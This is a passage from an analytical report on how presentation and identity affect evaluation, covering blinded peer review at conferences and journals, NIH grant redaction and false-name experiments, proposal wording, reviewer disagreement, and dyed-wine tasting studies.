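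### Did the names carry useful information?

Hiding authors' names could lead reviewers to choose worse papers if good authors tend to write good papers, because the names would then be evidence of quality. Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, tested this at the 2020 meeting of Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. Uchida randomly assigned 245 reviewers to see authors' names or not, then sent each of the 657 submissions to two reviewers from each group. Reviewers gave each submission one score from 1 to 10, based on a short abstract and a two-page summary, not the full paper. The conference used these scores to decide which papers to accept.

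| Person submitting the paper | Average score, names shown | Average score, names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Not a student | 6.26 | 5.92 |
| Student | 5.73 | 5.74 |
| At a top-20 institution | 6.41 | 6.12 |
| At a lower-ranked institution | 5.62 | 5.59 |

Hiding names removed about two thirds of the score gap between students and others, and about a third of the gap between institutions. The gaps narrowed because the favoured groups' scores fell, not because anyone else's rose. The evidence is stronger for students than for institutions, but even the student result is borderline (p = 0.07) after a correction for testing four traits.

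Cosyne accepted about 60 percent of submissions. If it had used only the scores given with names shown, students' acceptance rate would have been 12 percentage points lower than other applicants'. With only the blind scores, it would have been 1 point lower. Blinding would barely have changed the gap between institutions at this acceptance rate, but at a 30 percent acceptance rate it would have cut the gap from 17 points to 7.

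Five years later, Uchida looked up each paper's citations and whether a journal had published it. Scores given with names shown didn't predict these outcomes better than scores given without them, as they should have if the names had given reviewers useful information that the summaries lacked. A paper that ranked 10 percentiles higher in the scores ranked 2.6 percentiles higher in citations, whether or not reviewers saw names. For publication, weighted by the journal's impact factor, the figures were 1.8 percentiles with names and 2.2 without.

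Selecting papers by blind scores would also have yielded about as many citations per paper as selecting them by scores from reviewers who could see the names. Uchida rules out an average loss of more than 5 citations and treats this as small because it is about 0.1 standard deviations. But submissions averaged only 26 citations, so the loss could still be nearly a fifth of that average.

The comparison is also less sensitive than it sounds, because 70 percent of the papers selected with names shown would also have been selected with names hidden. For the two sets to differ by 5 citations on average, the other 30 percent must differ from their replacements by about 17. Uchida estimates that 25 of those 30 percentage points come from the luck of which reviewers a paper drew, not from hiding names.

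A sharper test uses later citations to compare papers that blind reviewers rated equally. Papers from lower-ranked institutions received 12 fewer citations than those from the top 20, but among papers with the same blind score, the difference was only about 2 and could easily be zero. A single reviewer's score is noisy, so Uchida used each paper's second blind score to correct for the error in the first. The institution therefore predicted citations, but reviewers could get nearly all of that information from the summary.

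Students' papers, compared in the same way, had almost the same number of citations as other papers and were 8 percentage points more likely to be published. Reviewers who saw the names still scored students' papers 0.28 points lower, which seems to have been a mistake.

Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, since the people who cite papers see the authors' names too. But if fame attracts citations regardless of merit, scores given with names shown should have predicted citations better than scores given with names hidden, and they didn't. Acceptance might also have caused some of the later success, but Uchida compared papers just above and just below the cutoff and found no clear sign of this.

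In 2024 Uchida asked reviewers at the same conference to predict submissions' citations and how engaging the talks would be. Reviewers expected students' papers to get about 5 fewer citations than equally well-rated papers by others, but the actual difference in the earlier experiment was about half a citation. They also expected students to give less engaging talks, and this expectation explains most of the student gap in Uchida's model. A conference has good reason to care about talks, but Uchida had no record of how good the talks were.

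Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment, *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, in which 530 conference submissions were reviewed both with and without names. Among those that became talks, neither the reviewers' ratings nor the authors' characteristics predicted how good the talk was. Both kinds of review predicted later publication about equally well, as at Cosyne. Visible names helped papers whose first author was a PhD student, the reverse of what Uchida found, so whether the bias favours students may depend on the field.

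Uchida attributes the gap between institutions to "residual drivers such as animus", meaning dislike of lower-ranked institutions or a preference for famous ones. The evidence is thin. Among papers with equal blind scores, the gap was 0.19 points with a standard error of 0.18, so there may be no gap for animus to explain.

### When reviewers guess the author

Blinding fails when a reviewer recognises the work. The rates below are hard to compare because each venue counted something different.

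| Venue | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *BMJ*, 1998 trial | 42% of reviewers identified the authors correctly | PLOS Blogs |
| *Functional Ecology*, first two years of the trial | 53% of reviewers guessed whose work it was | PLOS Blogs |
| Cosyne, 2019 reviews | 37% of reviews offered a guess; 15% named the right person | Uchida |
| Cosyne, 2024 reviews | 39% offered a guess; 14% named the right person | Uchida |

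Most guesses at Cosyne were wrong. But answering was optional, and some reviewers who recognised the author may have left the box empty.

Reviewers may already know who wrote a paper, for example from a talk or a preprint. The theoretical computer science conference ITCS 2023 asked reviewers whether they did when they submitted each review. *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (Shah, 2023) reports that, in 451 of the reviews, 24 percent of responses were that the reviewer knew the authors, 19 percent that they had a reasonable guess, and 56 percent that they had no idea. Shah also cites a study of two leading conferences in which more than a third of reviewers admitted searching online for a paper they were reviewing.

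If reviewers recognise a random share of authors and treat them as though their names were visible, blinding loses that share of its effect. At Cosyne's recognition rate of 15 percent, blinding would keep 85 percent of its effect. Consistent with this, Uchida's results hardly changed when papers that were already online were excluded, or when reviews that named the right person were excluded.

Recognition is unlikely to be random, though, because experts know famous colleagues' work best. Suppose 40 percent of reviewers had recognised the anonymous finance paper as Smith's, while nobody would have recognised it as Inoua's. Smith's rejection rate would then have been

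0.6 × 48 + 0.4 × 23 = 38 percent

while Inoua's would have stayed at 48. Leaky blinding would have left Smith with an unfair advantage of 10 points, which is still far better than the 42 points between them when reviewers saw the names.

Software makes it easier to recognise a paper's authors. Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2022), in *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, trained a neural network on the text of papers and the names in their bibliographies. It attributed up to 73 percent of papers correctly in sets with up to 2,000 authors. A reviewer no longer needs a specially trained system. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave language models only a title, an abstract and five candidate authors from the same field. The better model picked the right author 42 percent of the time, while 20 researchers did so 11 percent of the time.

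Gloire and Mitra describe the model's result as a nearly fourfold improvement over humans, but picking at random would succeed 20 percent of the time. The humans did worse than that, which suggests something odd about their task or the candidates they saw. It is fairer to say that the model did twice as well as chance. The model also chose from a short list that contained the right answer, whereas a reviewer would have to guess the candidates. However, the main model, Qwen2.5-72B, is now quite old, and newer ones may well do better.

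A conference can forbid reviewers to search for authors or ask a chatbot about them, but it can't easily enforce the rule. Huber and colleagues suggest that hiding names is still worthwhile because it at least lets reviewers remain ignorant if they want to.

Optional anonymity works less well than requiring it. Fox and colleagues warn that authors from rich and English-speaking countries, who gain most from being known, are the least likely to choose it. Shah reports that when one publisher's journals offered anonymity, authors chose it for only 22 percent of papers, although the acceptance rate for less prestigious authors rose.

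Journals also usually hide names only from reviewers. *Editors Are Biased Too* (2024), a reanalysis of the ecology trial, found that editors were more likely to invite a high-scoring paper for revision or resubmission if its first author was a man from a highly developed country. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the reviewers' bias and the paper's quality, which suggests that journals should hide names from editors until they have decided.

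Someone still has to check for conflicts of interest, and some theorists want to know who wrote a proof that is too long to verify in full. ITCS tried to meet both needs by revealing the names after each reviewer had submitted a score. Reviewers could then change their scores, and did so in 7.1 percent of reviews. The rate was 5.5 percent among reviewers who had known who the authors were all along and 7.5 percent among those who had no idea, so most changes probably had causes other than the names. The changes did not significantly favour authors from higher-ranked institutions. However, reviewers knew that the organisers would analyse any changes, which may have discouraged them from raising a score because of a famous name.

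## Identity, wording and scoring rules in grant review

Referees can try to judge a paper without regard to who wrote it, but funders often ask grant reviewers to consider who is applying. When the experiments below took place, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which distributes more than $34 billion a year for medical research, had reviewers score the investigator and the institution as well as the project. A good plan achieves little if the applicant can't carry it out. Blinding reviewers to the applicant's identity therefore removes evidence that the funder wanted them to use, along with any unfair advantage of a famous name.

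### Redacting 1,200 applications

Black applicants were 55 percent as likely as White applicants to win NIH funding between 2000 and 2006. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) examines whether reviewers' knowledge of the applicant contributes to this gap. The study used 1,200 real applications that NIH had already reviewed: 400 from Black investigators, 400 from White investigators matched to them on original scores and seven other characteristics, and 400 from White investigators chosen at random.

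Staff removed names, institutions and other identifying details from a copy of each application. Three new reviewers scored the original and three others scored the redacted copy. The table uses NIH's scale, on which 1 is the best score and 9 the worst.

| Applicants | Original | Redacted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.13 | 4.17 | +0.04 |
| White, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 | +0.16 |
| White, random | 3.76 | 4.01 | +0.25 |

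Redaction cut the gap between Black and matched White applicants from 0.20 to 0.10 SD, and the gap between Black and randomly chosen White applicants from 0.31 to 0.15 SD. As at the Cosyne conference, the gaps narrowed because the favoured group's scores got worse.

Redaction could still help Black applicants, because NIH funds the best-ranked applications and an applicant's rank improves when competitors score worse. If NIH funds a fifth of White applicants and scores follow a normal distribution, halving a gap of 0.20 SD between the two groups' scores raises Black applicants' chance of funding from 15 to 17 percent.

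It isn't certain that redaction halves the gap. In the preregistered test, redaction worsened matched White applicants' scores by 0.12 points more than Black applicants' scores, but the 95 percent interval runs from −0.05 to 0.29 (p = 0.17). A second analysis, with randomly chosen White applicants, found a significant difference. Nakamura and colleagues put more weight on the similar pattern in the two comparisons than on their p-values. But both comparisons use the same 400 Black applications, so if chance made redaction look harmless for those, it distorted both results.

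The gap between the matched groups isn't a clean measure of bias either. Their scores were almost identical when NIH first reviewed them (4.35 and 4.34), but the new reviewers scored them 0.23 points apart. Nakamura and colleagues think this is probably regression to the mean, since many of the White applications with mediocre scores had been unlucky the first time. The effect of redaction doesn't have this problem, because it is measured by comparing the original and redacted versions of each application.

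Reviewers could sometimes tell an applicant's race or identity despite the redaction. They recognised Black applicants as Black 58 percent of the time in the originals and 28 percent in the redacted copies, and they named the applicant or research group in 22 percent of reviews of redacted copies. Excluding the reviews in which they identified the applicant hardly changed the main result.

### A lost halo or missing context

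Nakamura and colleagues consider two explanations for why White applicants did worse after redaction. A halo effect may have inflated their original scores, because reviewers were impressed by an applicant's reputation, connections or university. Or redaction may have damaged the proposals, which applicants had written for reviewers who would know who they were. A leading user of some technique, for example, might have left out details of the method because reviewers would trust their expertise, so the proposal looks incomplete without the name. About 28 percent of the reviewers who saw redacted applications doubted that anyone could review such applications fairly and competently.

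Both explanations predict that established scientists, who are disproportionately White, lose most when names are removed, so the scores don't show which is right. Permanent blind review would keep removing the effect of a halo. But if scores fell because proposals relied on the applicant's name to make sense, applicants would soon learn to write ones that don't, and the White advantage would return.

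Any halo effect probably had more to do with status than with race itself. After adjustment for other characteristics, applications from institutions with little NIH funding scored about 0.6 points worse than the rest, while the remaining difference between Black and White applicants was 0.13 points. Reviewers who guessed that an applicant was Black gave slightly better scores, other things equal, though some may have suspected that the study was about race and tried not to look prejudiced.

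Some of what looks like a halo effect may also be fair evidence. A scientist who has finished three similar projects is more likely to finish a fourth. Uchida could test whether names helped reviewers at Cosyne predict later success, but the NIH experiment couldn't, because it didn't follow the projects.

From 2020 the Arnold and Mabel Beckman Foundation, a private American funder, blinded its initial review by telling young scientists to leave their names and institutions out of the technical proposal in their initial application. Hultgren, Patras and Hicks (2024), in *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications*, compared the four years before the change with the years after it. Applicants from the ten most prestigious institutions had been 1.6 times as likely as the average applicant to reach the next stage, and this fell to 1.2 times. For applicants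 from unranked institutions, the figure rose from 0.70 to 0.88. Blinding did not noticeably change the results by gender.

Part of that improvement is only apparent, because ratios like these tend to shrink when more people succeed. The foundation received fewer applications after the change and invited about 43 percent of applicants to the next stage, up from 30 percent. If we assume normally distributed scores to adjust for the easier cutoff, the lead of the top ten institutions over the unranked ones fell from about 0.75 to 0.35 SD. That is still a large reduction, and missing context is unlikely to explain it, because these applicants knew that reviewers wouldn't see their names. But the reviewers and applicants changed every year, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment.

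A funder could settle this by asking all applicants to write for anonymous review, then showing their names to a random half of the reviewers. If the names still raised scores, missing context couldn't be the cause.

Redacting existing applications is too slow for routine use, because each one took 2 to 8 hours to redact and another 2 to 4 hours to check. Asking applicants to do it themselves, as the Beckman Foundation does, takes the funder very little work.

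### Changing only the name

Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *Little race or gender bias in an experiment of initial review*, changed applicants' names but not their records. They obtained 48 real NIH proposals, half of them funded and half unfunded, and presented each under several invented names. The first names, such as Todd, Kristin, Jamal and Latoya, were ones that Americans strongly associate with one race. They paid each of 412 scientists $300 to review three proposals, two under white men's names and the third under the name of a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman.

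The names made no significant difference to the scores. Proposals under white women's names scored 0.11 points better than the same proposals under white men's names, those under Black women's names scored 0.15 better, and those under Black men's names scored 0.13 worse. Across 4,536 variations of the analysis, 99.7 percent of the estimates showed no significant bias in favour of white or male applicants.

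Forscher and colleagues conclude that any bias must be negligible, which they define as less than half a point. They chose that threshold because it is a quarter of the gap between their stronger and weaker proposals. But the gap between Black and matched White applicants in the redaction experiment was only 0.23 points, so a bias well below the threshold could matter. The 95 percent interval for Black men extends to a penalty of 0.40 points. Averaging the results for Black men and Black women gives almost exactly zero, with an interval of roughly 0.2 points either way if the two estimates are independent. Names alone probably don't explain the full 0.23 points, but they could explain the 0.12 that redaction seems to have removed.

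A referee of Nakamura's paper also criticized the experiment's names as "laughably cartoonish" and complained that many reviewers had caught on. Nakamura and colleagues responded by deleting their reference to the study. Forscher's team had replaced 18 reviewers who guessed the study's purpose or who the real researchers were, and dropped 34 others who had learned, or probably learned, that the names were invented. No reanalysis can remove reviewers who kept their suspicions to themselves, and they may have scored applicants called Jamal or Latoya generously.

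The two experiments don't really conflict, because they hid different things. Forscher's reviewers saw the applicant's real institution and career record under a false name, so the experiment measures only the effect of the race and sex that a name suggests. Redaction hides the name, institution and record together. *Publications as predictors of racial and ethnic differences in NIH research awards* calls the false-name experiment "a very restrictive test of bias", since a name is only one of the ways race is embedded in a career. If reviewers favour graduates of famous laboratories, and Black scientists have had less chance to work in them, reviewers could disadvantage Black applicants without paying any attention to race, and only redaction would reveal this.

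### Word choice under blind review

Reviewers who don't know an applicant's name still see how the applicant writes. In *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray (2019) studied 6,794 proposals that US life scientists sent to the Gates Foundation between 2008 and 2017. Reviewers didn't know who the applicants were, but they scored women's proposals significantly lower than men's. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for topic, publication record and earlier applications.

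Word choice seemed to explain much of the gender gap. Women used more "narrow" words, which MIT Sloan describes as "highly concentrated in a small number of topics", and fewer "broad" words, which appear in proposals of every kind. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals with narrow words. After adjusting for word choice, the gap shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. The abstract describes the gap as fully mediated by the text, but the remaining gap may not be zero even though it isn't statistically significant.

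The broad words that reviewers preferred did not predict more publications or NIH grants afterwards, and if anything predicted slightly worse results. This suggests reviewers were responding partly to style, and it makes the gender gap harder to defend as a difference in quality.

These proposals were not rewritten for the study, so their wording may differ because their content does. A plan to block one enzyme in one parasite needs narrow words, however confident its author. Kolev and colleagues controlled for fine categories of topic, but they acknowledge that women and men may also have taken different approaches within a topic. Some of their analyses count words that tended to appear in highly scored proposals. Adjusting for those words could hide a gap between women's and men's scores whatever its cause, because the list will include words from good proposals even if the words themselves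 didn't influence reviewers. An experiment could give reviewers the same project in broad and narrow language, as Feld's team did with edited papers. It would also test the common advice to be more specific. FHI 360's *Do I write like a girl?* describes giving colleagues that advice on a Gates proposal just before the study appeared.

Different funders also seem to reward different language. In *Gender Differences in Scientific Communication and Their Impact on Grant Funding Decisions*, Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray (2020) compared applications to the Gates Foundation and NIH. Women wrote more readable and concrete abstracts than men at both. Concrete language improved the odds of funding at the Gates Foundation, which should have helped women there. NIH favoured projects covering a narrower range of medical subjects, and this should have hurt women's chances.

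These differences in style were tiny, between about 0.04 and 0.08 SD. If making an abstract more concrete by a full SD raised the chance of funding by 5 percentage points, a gender difference of 0.08 SD would change women's chances by only 0.4 points. The economics blog post *Do men and women pitch science* (2025) objects that the study can't show whether style explains a gender gap, because its analysis of funding controls for gender. That objection seems mistaken, because comparing applicants of the same gender is a sensible way to estimate the effect of style, and multiplying that effect by the gender difference in style gives style's contribution to the gap.

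Danish evidence also suggests that writing style doesn't explain gender gaps in funding. *Ungendered writing* (Horbach, Schneider and Sainte-Marie, 2022) applied similar measures to the full text of 1,560 applications that a private funder had reviewed blind, and found only minimal differences between men and women. *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025) found a small gender gap, mostly in the life sciences, among 2,041 applications to the Villum Experiment, which also uses blind review. The gap disappeared once the analysis accounted for applicants' disciplines and experience. A gender gap under blind review may therefore have nothing to do with reviewers or writing style.

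Clear writing may matter more than any of these differences between men and women. In the redaction experiment, reviewers also rated whether each application was organised, well written and easy to follow. Each extra point on that rating went with an overall score about half a point better. But reviewers gave this rating after scoring the science, so those who liked a project may have rated its writing more generously.

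### How much reviewers disagree

Two reviewers of the same proposal often give very different scores, which limits what blinding or better forms can achieve. Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers score 25 NIH applications in a close imitation of NIH's process and found no agreement among the reviewers' scores. The applications varied little in quality, which makes agreement look worse than it would across everything NIH receives.

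The redaction experiment covered a wider range and allows a rough estimate. It split the variation in scores into differences between applications (a variance of 0.61) and everything else, mainly disagreement between reviewers (2.04). The expected correlation between two reviewers of the same application is then

0.61 / (0.61 + 2.04) = 0.23

and for the averages of two separate groups of three reviewers it is

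0.61 / (0.61 + 2.04 / 3) = 0.47.

So more than half of the variation in a three-reviewer average comes from the choice of reviewers. If NIH sent an application to three other reviewers, its average would typically change by about 1.2 points (√(2 × 2.04 / 3)). Redaction changed the average of the matched White applications by 0.16 points. Even a perfect remedy for bias would leave most of the variation between reviewers in place, and few applicants could tell from their own scores that anything had changed.

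Adding reviewers reduces the role of luck, but each application would need about 13 to bring the correlation up to 0.8. It also increases the effect of any bias the reviewers share, because average scores become less spread out. A gap of 0.23 points equals 0.20 SD with three reviewers per application, but 0.26 SD with 13. If a fifth of the favoured group succeeds, the other group's chance falls from 15 percent with three reviewers to between 13 and 14 percent with 13. Funders that want fair decisions therefore need to reduce bias as well as noise.

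Real panels also discuss the applications, but neither the redaction experiment nor Forscher's included discussion. Most panel members haven't read a given proposal and rely on the reviews of those who have. According to *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, the scores of members who haven't read the proposal average only 0.06 points above those of the assigned reviewers. Discussion may produce agreement mainly by spreading the assigned reviewers' opinions, including their mistakes.

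### Separate scores for separate criteria

For many years NIH reviewers scored a proposal's significance, investigator, innovation, approach and environment separately, then gave an overall impact score. No formula connected the separate scores to the overall one, so a reviewer who admired the applicant could give that admiration any weight in the overall score, even if a funder hoped that separate scoring would limit the halo effect.

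Reviewers' freedom in setting the overall score doesn't seem to have caused the racial gap. Erosheva and colleagues (2020) found that, in preliminary scores on NIH applications from 2014 to 2016, differences in the scores for individual criteria fully accounted for Black applicants' worse overall scores. Calculating the overall score by a fixed formula would therefore have left the gap about as large. Scoring criteria separately didn't confine the effect of prestige in Okike's orthopaedics experiment either, where famous names raised even the ratings of the methods.

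Removing the score for the person may work better. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that women who apply for grants generally succeed as often as men, except when reviewers focus on the quality of the researcher instead of the proposal. In January 2025 NIH stopped asking for numerical scores for investigator and environment. Reviewers now state only whether the team's expertise and resources are sufficient for the project, which should make it harder for a famous applicant to earn extra credit for exceeding what the project needs. Reviewers still see the applicant's name, which can affect how they judge the science.

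In 2020, the European Commission dropped numerical scores from individual reviews in one of its training schemes, keeping them only for the panel's joint report. *Are numerical scores important for grant assessment?* (2024) compared about 1,500 proposals from the 2019 call, the last with individual scores, with a similar number from the 2020 call. The tone and length of reviewers' comments hardly changed, but the study didn't measure whether the decisions became fairer.

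*Bias in Grant Peer Review* (Bento, 2025) is a registered trial of a more ambitious review form, with 133 proposals. Before filling in the usual scores, reviewers list a project's possible outcomes, rate the value of each from 0 to 10 and estimate its probability. The project's expected value is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. The registry entry, last updated in October 2025, contains no results. The trial mainly tests whether reviewers avoid risky projects, but the method could also reduce halo effects by making reviewers think about specific outcomes before they form a general opinion.

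The trial's design will make the results hard to interpret. The first three people to start reviewing a proposal get the ordinary form and the fourth gets the new one, so any difference between early and late starters will look like an effect of the form. The trial also compares rankings based on three ordinary reviews with rankings based on one new review. If reviewers agree as little as they did in the redaction experiment, the new rankings will be much noisier even if the form is better.

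The new form could even create its own presentation effect. A reviewer who sees one outcome worth 8 points with a 50 percent chance gives the project an expected value of 4. If the proposal also mentions a by-product worth 6 points with a 40 percent chance, the total rises to 6.4, so applicants would soon learn to list every benefit they can think of.

### Font and page rules

NIH leaves applicants less freedom over layout than over wording. Type must be at least 11 points, with no more than 15 characters per horizontal inch and six lines per vertical inch. Margins must be at least half an inch. Applicants can still choose a serif or sans serif font.

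These rules mainly stop applicants from squeezing in more text. The research plan in a standard NIH application can't exceed 12 pages, and shrinking the type and spacing from 11 to 10 points would make room for about 21 percent more words. Without a minimum size, reviewers would be comparing proposals that differ in amount of content as well as appearance.

No experiment seems to have tested whether a grant proposal's font or layout changes its score, and the typesetting studies of papers and abstracts are too weak to show whether it does. Changing a font takes minutes, so such an experiment would be much easier to prepare than one on redaction, but it would need almost as many reviews. With 400 proposals and six reviewers for each, it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.17 points, roughly how much redaction worsened the matched White applicants' scores, but it would probably miss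 a smaller one.

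## Colour in expert wine tasting

Several researchers have run experiments on whether a wine's appearance sways tasters. Appearance is easy to change, since an odourless red dye alters how a white wine looks and very little else. In the best-known experiment, reported in *The Color of Odors* (Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu, 2001), tasters in Bordeaux described a dyed white wine with the words they had used a week earlier for a red one.

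*Resolving the apparent paradox of multisensory expertise* argues that this experiment can't support any claim about expertise, because the tasters were undergraduates. People often cite the experiment as proof that colour fools wine experts.

### Fifteen thousand tasting notes

Morrot and colleagues started with existing professional tasting notes: 7,000 by the critic Robert Parker, 3,000 by the French journalist Jacques Dupont, 3,000 from a French guidebook and 2,000 by a winemaker. A computer program grouped words that tended to occur together in each collection. In all four collections, the first split was between a vocabulary for red wines and one for whites. The smells in the red vocabulary were mostly those of red or dark things, such as cherries and tobacco, while the white vocabulary had those of pale or yellow things, such as honey and butter. In Dupont's notes, all 103 uses of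 "lemon" belonged to the white vocabulary and 84 percent of the 309 uses of "cherry" to the red.

Red wines may really smell more of dark fruit, so the pattern in the notes doesn't show that colour influenced the writers. In *Olfactory specificity of red- and black-berry fruit aromas in red wines*, Pineau, Barbe and colleagues, including Dubourdieu, had tasters rate red and white wines in dark glasses. Berry aromas were more specific to the reds even though the tasters couldn't see the wines' colour. Much of the pattern might therefore remain if critics tasted blindfolded.

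### The dyed wine

To separate colour from smell, Morrot's team coloured a white Bordeaux with anthocyanins, the pigments in the skins of black grapes. They first checked that the dye had no smell by giving fifty people six tests each, using opaque glasses. In each test, participants tried to pick the odd one out of three samples that differed only in the dye. They chose correctly in 120 of 300 tests, and guessing would have produced about 100. The team concluded that people could not tell the wines apart.

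That conclusion is wrong, or at least too strong. The standard deviation of the number of lucky guesses is √(300 × 1/3 × 2/3) = 8.2, so 120 is well over two standard deviations above 100. Chance would produce a result that high only about 1 percent of the time. The difference must have been faint, though. If people noticed it in a share d of the tests and guessed in the rest, then

1/3 + (2/3) × d = 120/300

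and d is 0.1. They may also have noticed a taste instead of a smell. A difference that people detect one time in ten is unlikely to make a white wine smell like a red one, but the dye was not perfectly neutral.

The main experiment used 54 wine-science undergraduates at the University of Bordeaux. In the first session, each student compared the white wine with a real red, listed words for their smells, and marked which of the two wines had each smell more strongly. A week later, the students got their own lists back in alphabetical order, without the marks. This time the two glasses held the white wine and the same wine dyed red, and the students again had to choose one wine for each word. They mostly gave the dyed wine the words they had given the red, not the ones they had given the white.

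The students' odour words therefore followed colour, but the experiment can't show how much the dye changed the smell they perceived, because they couldn't answer "both equally" or "neither". Suppose a real red smells 5 points more of cherry than the white on a 10-point scale, and dyeing the white adds only 0.2 points. If the random error in comparing two glasses has a standard deviation of 0.1 points, students will choose the real red over the white every time and the dyed wine over the white 98 percent of the time. The counts would be almost the same, although the first difference is 25 times the second.

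Morrot and colleagues didn't ask which wine was better, so their result doesn't show that presentation affects scores. It also doesn't show that people can't tell red wine from white, because in the team's separate tests, people who smelled a wine without seeing it named the right colour close to 70 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

Later work suggests that people are quite good at telling a wine's colour by smell. *Beyond Sight* (Coman, Luchian and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which Ballester and colleagues asked experts and novices to sort 18 wines into red, white and rosé by smell alone. Both groups recognised the reds and whites but not the rosés, and the experts did no better than the novices. A third group, a trained panel, described the wines from dark glasses and still named dark things when describing the reds and yellow or orange things when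 describing the whites.

Coman and colleagues gave 21 qualified tasters white and red wines made from the same black grapes. The tasters could tell the two apart in opaque glasses, which suggests that winemaking alone makes a noticeable difference. But this was an easier test, because the tasters drank the wines and could feel the astringency of the reds. The wines also came in runs of two to four of the same colour, so a taster who noticed one change could guess the next few wines.

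### Rating scales

In *How to transform the odor of a white wine into a red*, Twistel, Von Castell and Oberfeld-Twistel (2022) criticised Morrot's forced choice and used ratings instead. Their tasters rated the smells of a German white wine, the same wine dyed red, and a real red. They rated red-wine smells as stronger in the dyed wine than in the undyed one, so the direction of Morrot's result doesn't depend on the forced choice.

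The tasters also rated the wines in black glasses and found some red-wine smells in the white wine, though weaker than in the red. Twistel and colleagues suggest that a red colour directs attention to smells that are already there. Morrot's team had called the effect a perceptual illusion. A more mundane possibility is that tasters smell nothing different and write down what they think a red wine should smell of.

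Researchers could find out by adapting the pub experiment with vinegar in the beer. They could let everyone smell the dyed wine in a black glass, then show half of them its colour before they rate it. If the ratings shifted as much as when people see the colour from the start, tasters would be reasoning from the colour after smelling the wine.

Parr, White and Heatherbell (2003) report the most careful test with experts in *The Nose Knows*. They recruited 29 New Zealand winemakers, judges and other experts, along with 23 social drinkers. Each person smelled a Chardonnay and a Pinot noir and chose two words to describe each. Participants then rated how strongly those four words applied to 16 samples, including the Chardonnay dyed red. Half the samples were in clear glasses and half in opaque ones.

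The experts rated the dyed Chardonnay higher on their white-wine words when they couldn't see it. The same dyed wine went into both kinds of glass, so any smell from the dye would have affected both ratings equally, which removes the main doubt about Morrot's experiment. Seeing the red colour weakened the experts' judgment but didn't reverse it, since they still rated the wine higher on their white-wine words than on their red-wine words.

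The social drinkers rated both sets of words about equally for the dyed wine, and their ratings did not differ significantly when an opaque glass hid the colour. Parr and colleagues think the red colour confused the drinkers. Given the opaque-glass result, it is more likely that the drinkers found the task too hard or that the dye had a faint smell.

### Why experts might be easier to mislead

Experts have learned which smells go with which colours, so a false colour gives them more to be wrong about. Suppose half of all red wines have a blackcurrant aroma, but only 5 percent of white wines do. A taster notices a hint of blackcurrant in 80 percent of the wines that have the aroma and, by mistake, in 20 percent of those that don't. After a hint in a red wine, the chance that the aroma is really there is

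(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80 percent.

The same calculation for a white wine gives 17 percent. An expert who knows this will write "blackcurrant" after a hint in a red wine and ignore the same hint in a white. A novice who doesn't connect the aroma with either colour will write it down in both cases, because the hint is right 60 percent of the time across equal numbers of reds and whites.

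| Taster | Writes "blackcurrant" for a white wine | For the same wine dyed red | Wrong about the aroma in undyed wines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 23% | 12.5% |
| Novice | 23% | 23% | 20% |

The dye sways only experts, who make fewer mistakes than other tasters with ordinary wine. They have learned how colour relates to flavour, and an experiment with dyed wine makes that knowledge look like bias. Similarly, a teacher who has learned that neat students tend to be careful will look biased in an experiment that assigns neatness at random.

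The evidence that experts are swayed more is suggestive but not strong. Parr and colleagues cite a 1963 experiment by Pangborn and colleagues, who added food colouring to white wines and found that it affected experienced tasters' judgments of sweetness more than other people's. In the Chardonnay experiment, the effect of seeing the colour was significant among experts but not among social drinkers. This doesn't establish a difference between the groups, because the social drinkers' ratings were more erratic and an effect of the same size could easily have gone undetected.

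In the largest study, Wang and Spence gave 168 people a white wine, a rosé, and the same white wine dyed to match the rosé. According to *Wine psychology*, a review, the tasters included 79 experts, 62 people with some wine education and 22 beginners. They picked three words for each wine's aroma and three for its flavour from a long list. *Fake rosé news* (Wright, 2019) reports that the dye shifted their aroma choices from green apple and pear to strawberry and rose.

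Experts' aroma words for the dyed wine and the real rosé had a similarity of 0.89, where 1 means identical profiles. The similarity was also 0.89 among people with some wine education, but only 0.59 among beginners. If that gap is real, a few classes may be enough to make people describe the dyed wine as much like a rosé as experts do.

*Resolving the apparent paradox of multisensory expertise* reanalyses these data by measuring how much closer the dyed wine's profile was to the rosé's than to the white's. The experts' figure exceeded the beginners' by 0.32, with a 95 percent interval from −0.04 to 0.64. When the analysis grouped the words into seven categories, the difference was 0.40, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.72. The difference was therefore statistically significant only in the grouped analysis.

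Because there were few beginners, their aroma profile for each wine rests on only about 66 word choices, compared with about 237 for the experts. Having fewer choices also makes the profiles noisier, and noise makes any two profiles look less alike. Some of the gap between 0.59 and 0.89 would probably appear even if beginners and experts responded to colour in the same way. Recalculating the similarity for random groups of 22 experts would show how much of the gap comes from group size.

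Rosé is also the wine for which colour should matter most. Ballester's tasters couldn't recognise it by smell, so anyone describing a pink wine has little besides its colour to rely on. Readers of barely legible essays seem to rely on their expectations in the same way.

Wang and Spence also asked people how much they liked the wines, so theirs is one of the few dye experiments to measure a presentation effect in this report's sense. People liked the dyed wine less than the same wine undyed. They also found it harder to describe than the real rosé, so perhaps they liked it less because its colour didn't match its taste.

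### Wines in their natural colours

Judges are rarely served dyed wine, so experiments with ordinary wine are a better guide to practice. Nguyen and Durner (2024), in *SENSORY EVALUATION OF WINE AROMA*, had experts rate 48 red and white wines from around the world, first in black glasses and then in clear ones. In black glasses, the experts found "white" aromas in the red wines and "red" aromas in the white wines. Once they could see the colour, their ratings for citrus, green fruit and stone fruit generally rose for the whites and fell for the reds. Ratings for red fruit, dark fruit and oak showed the opposite pattern.

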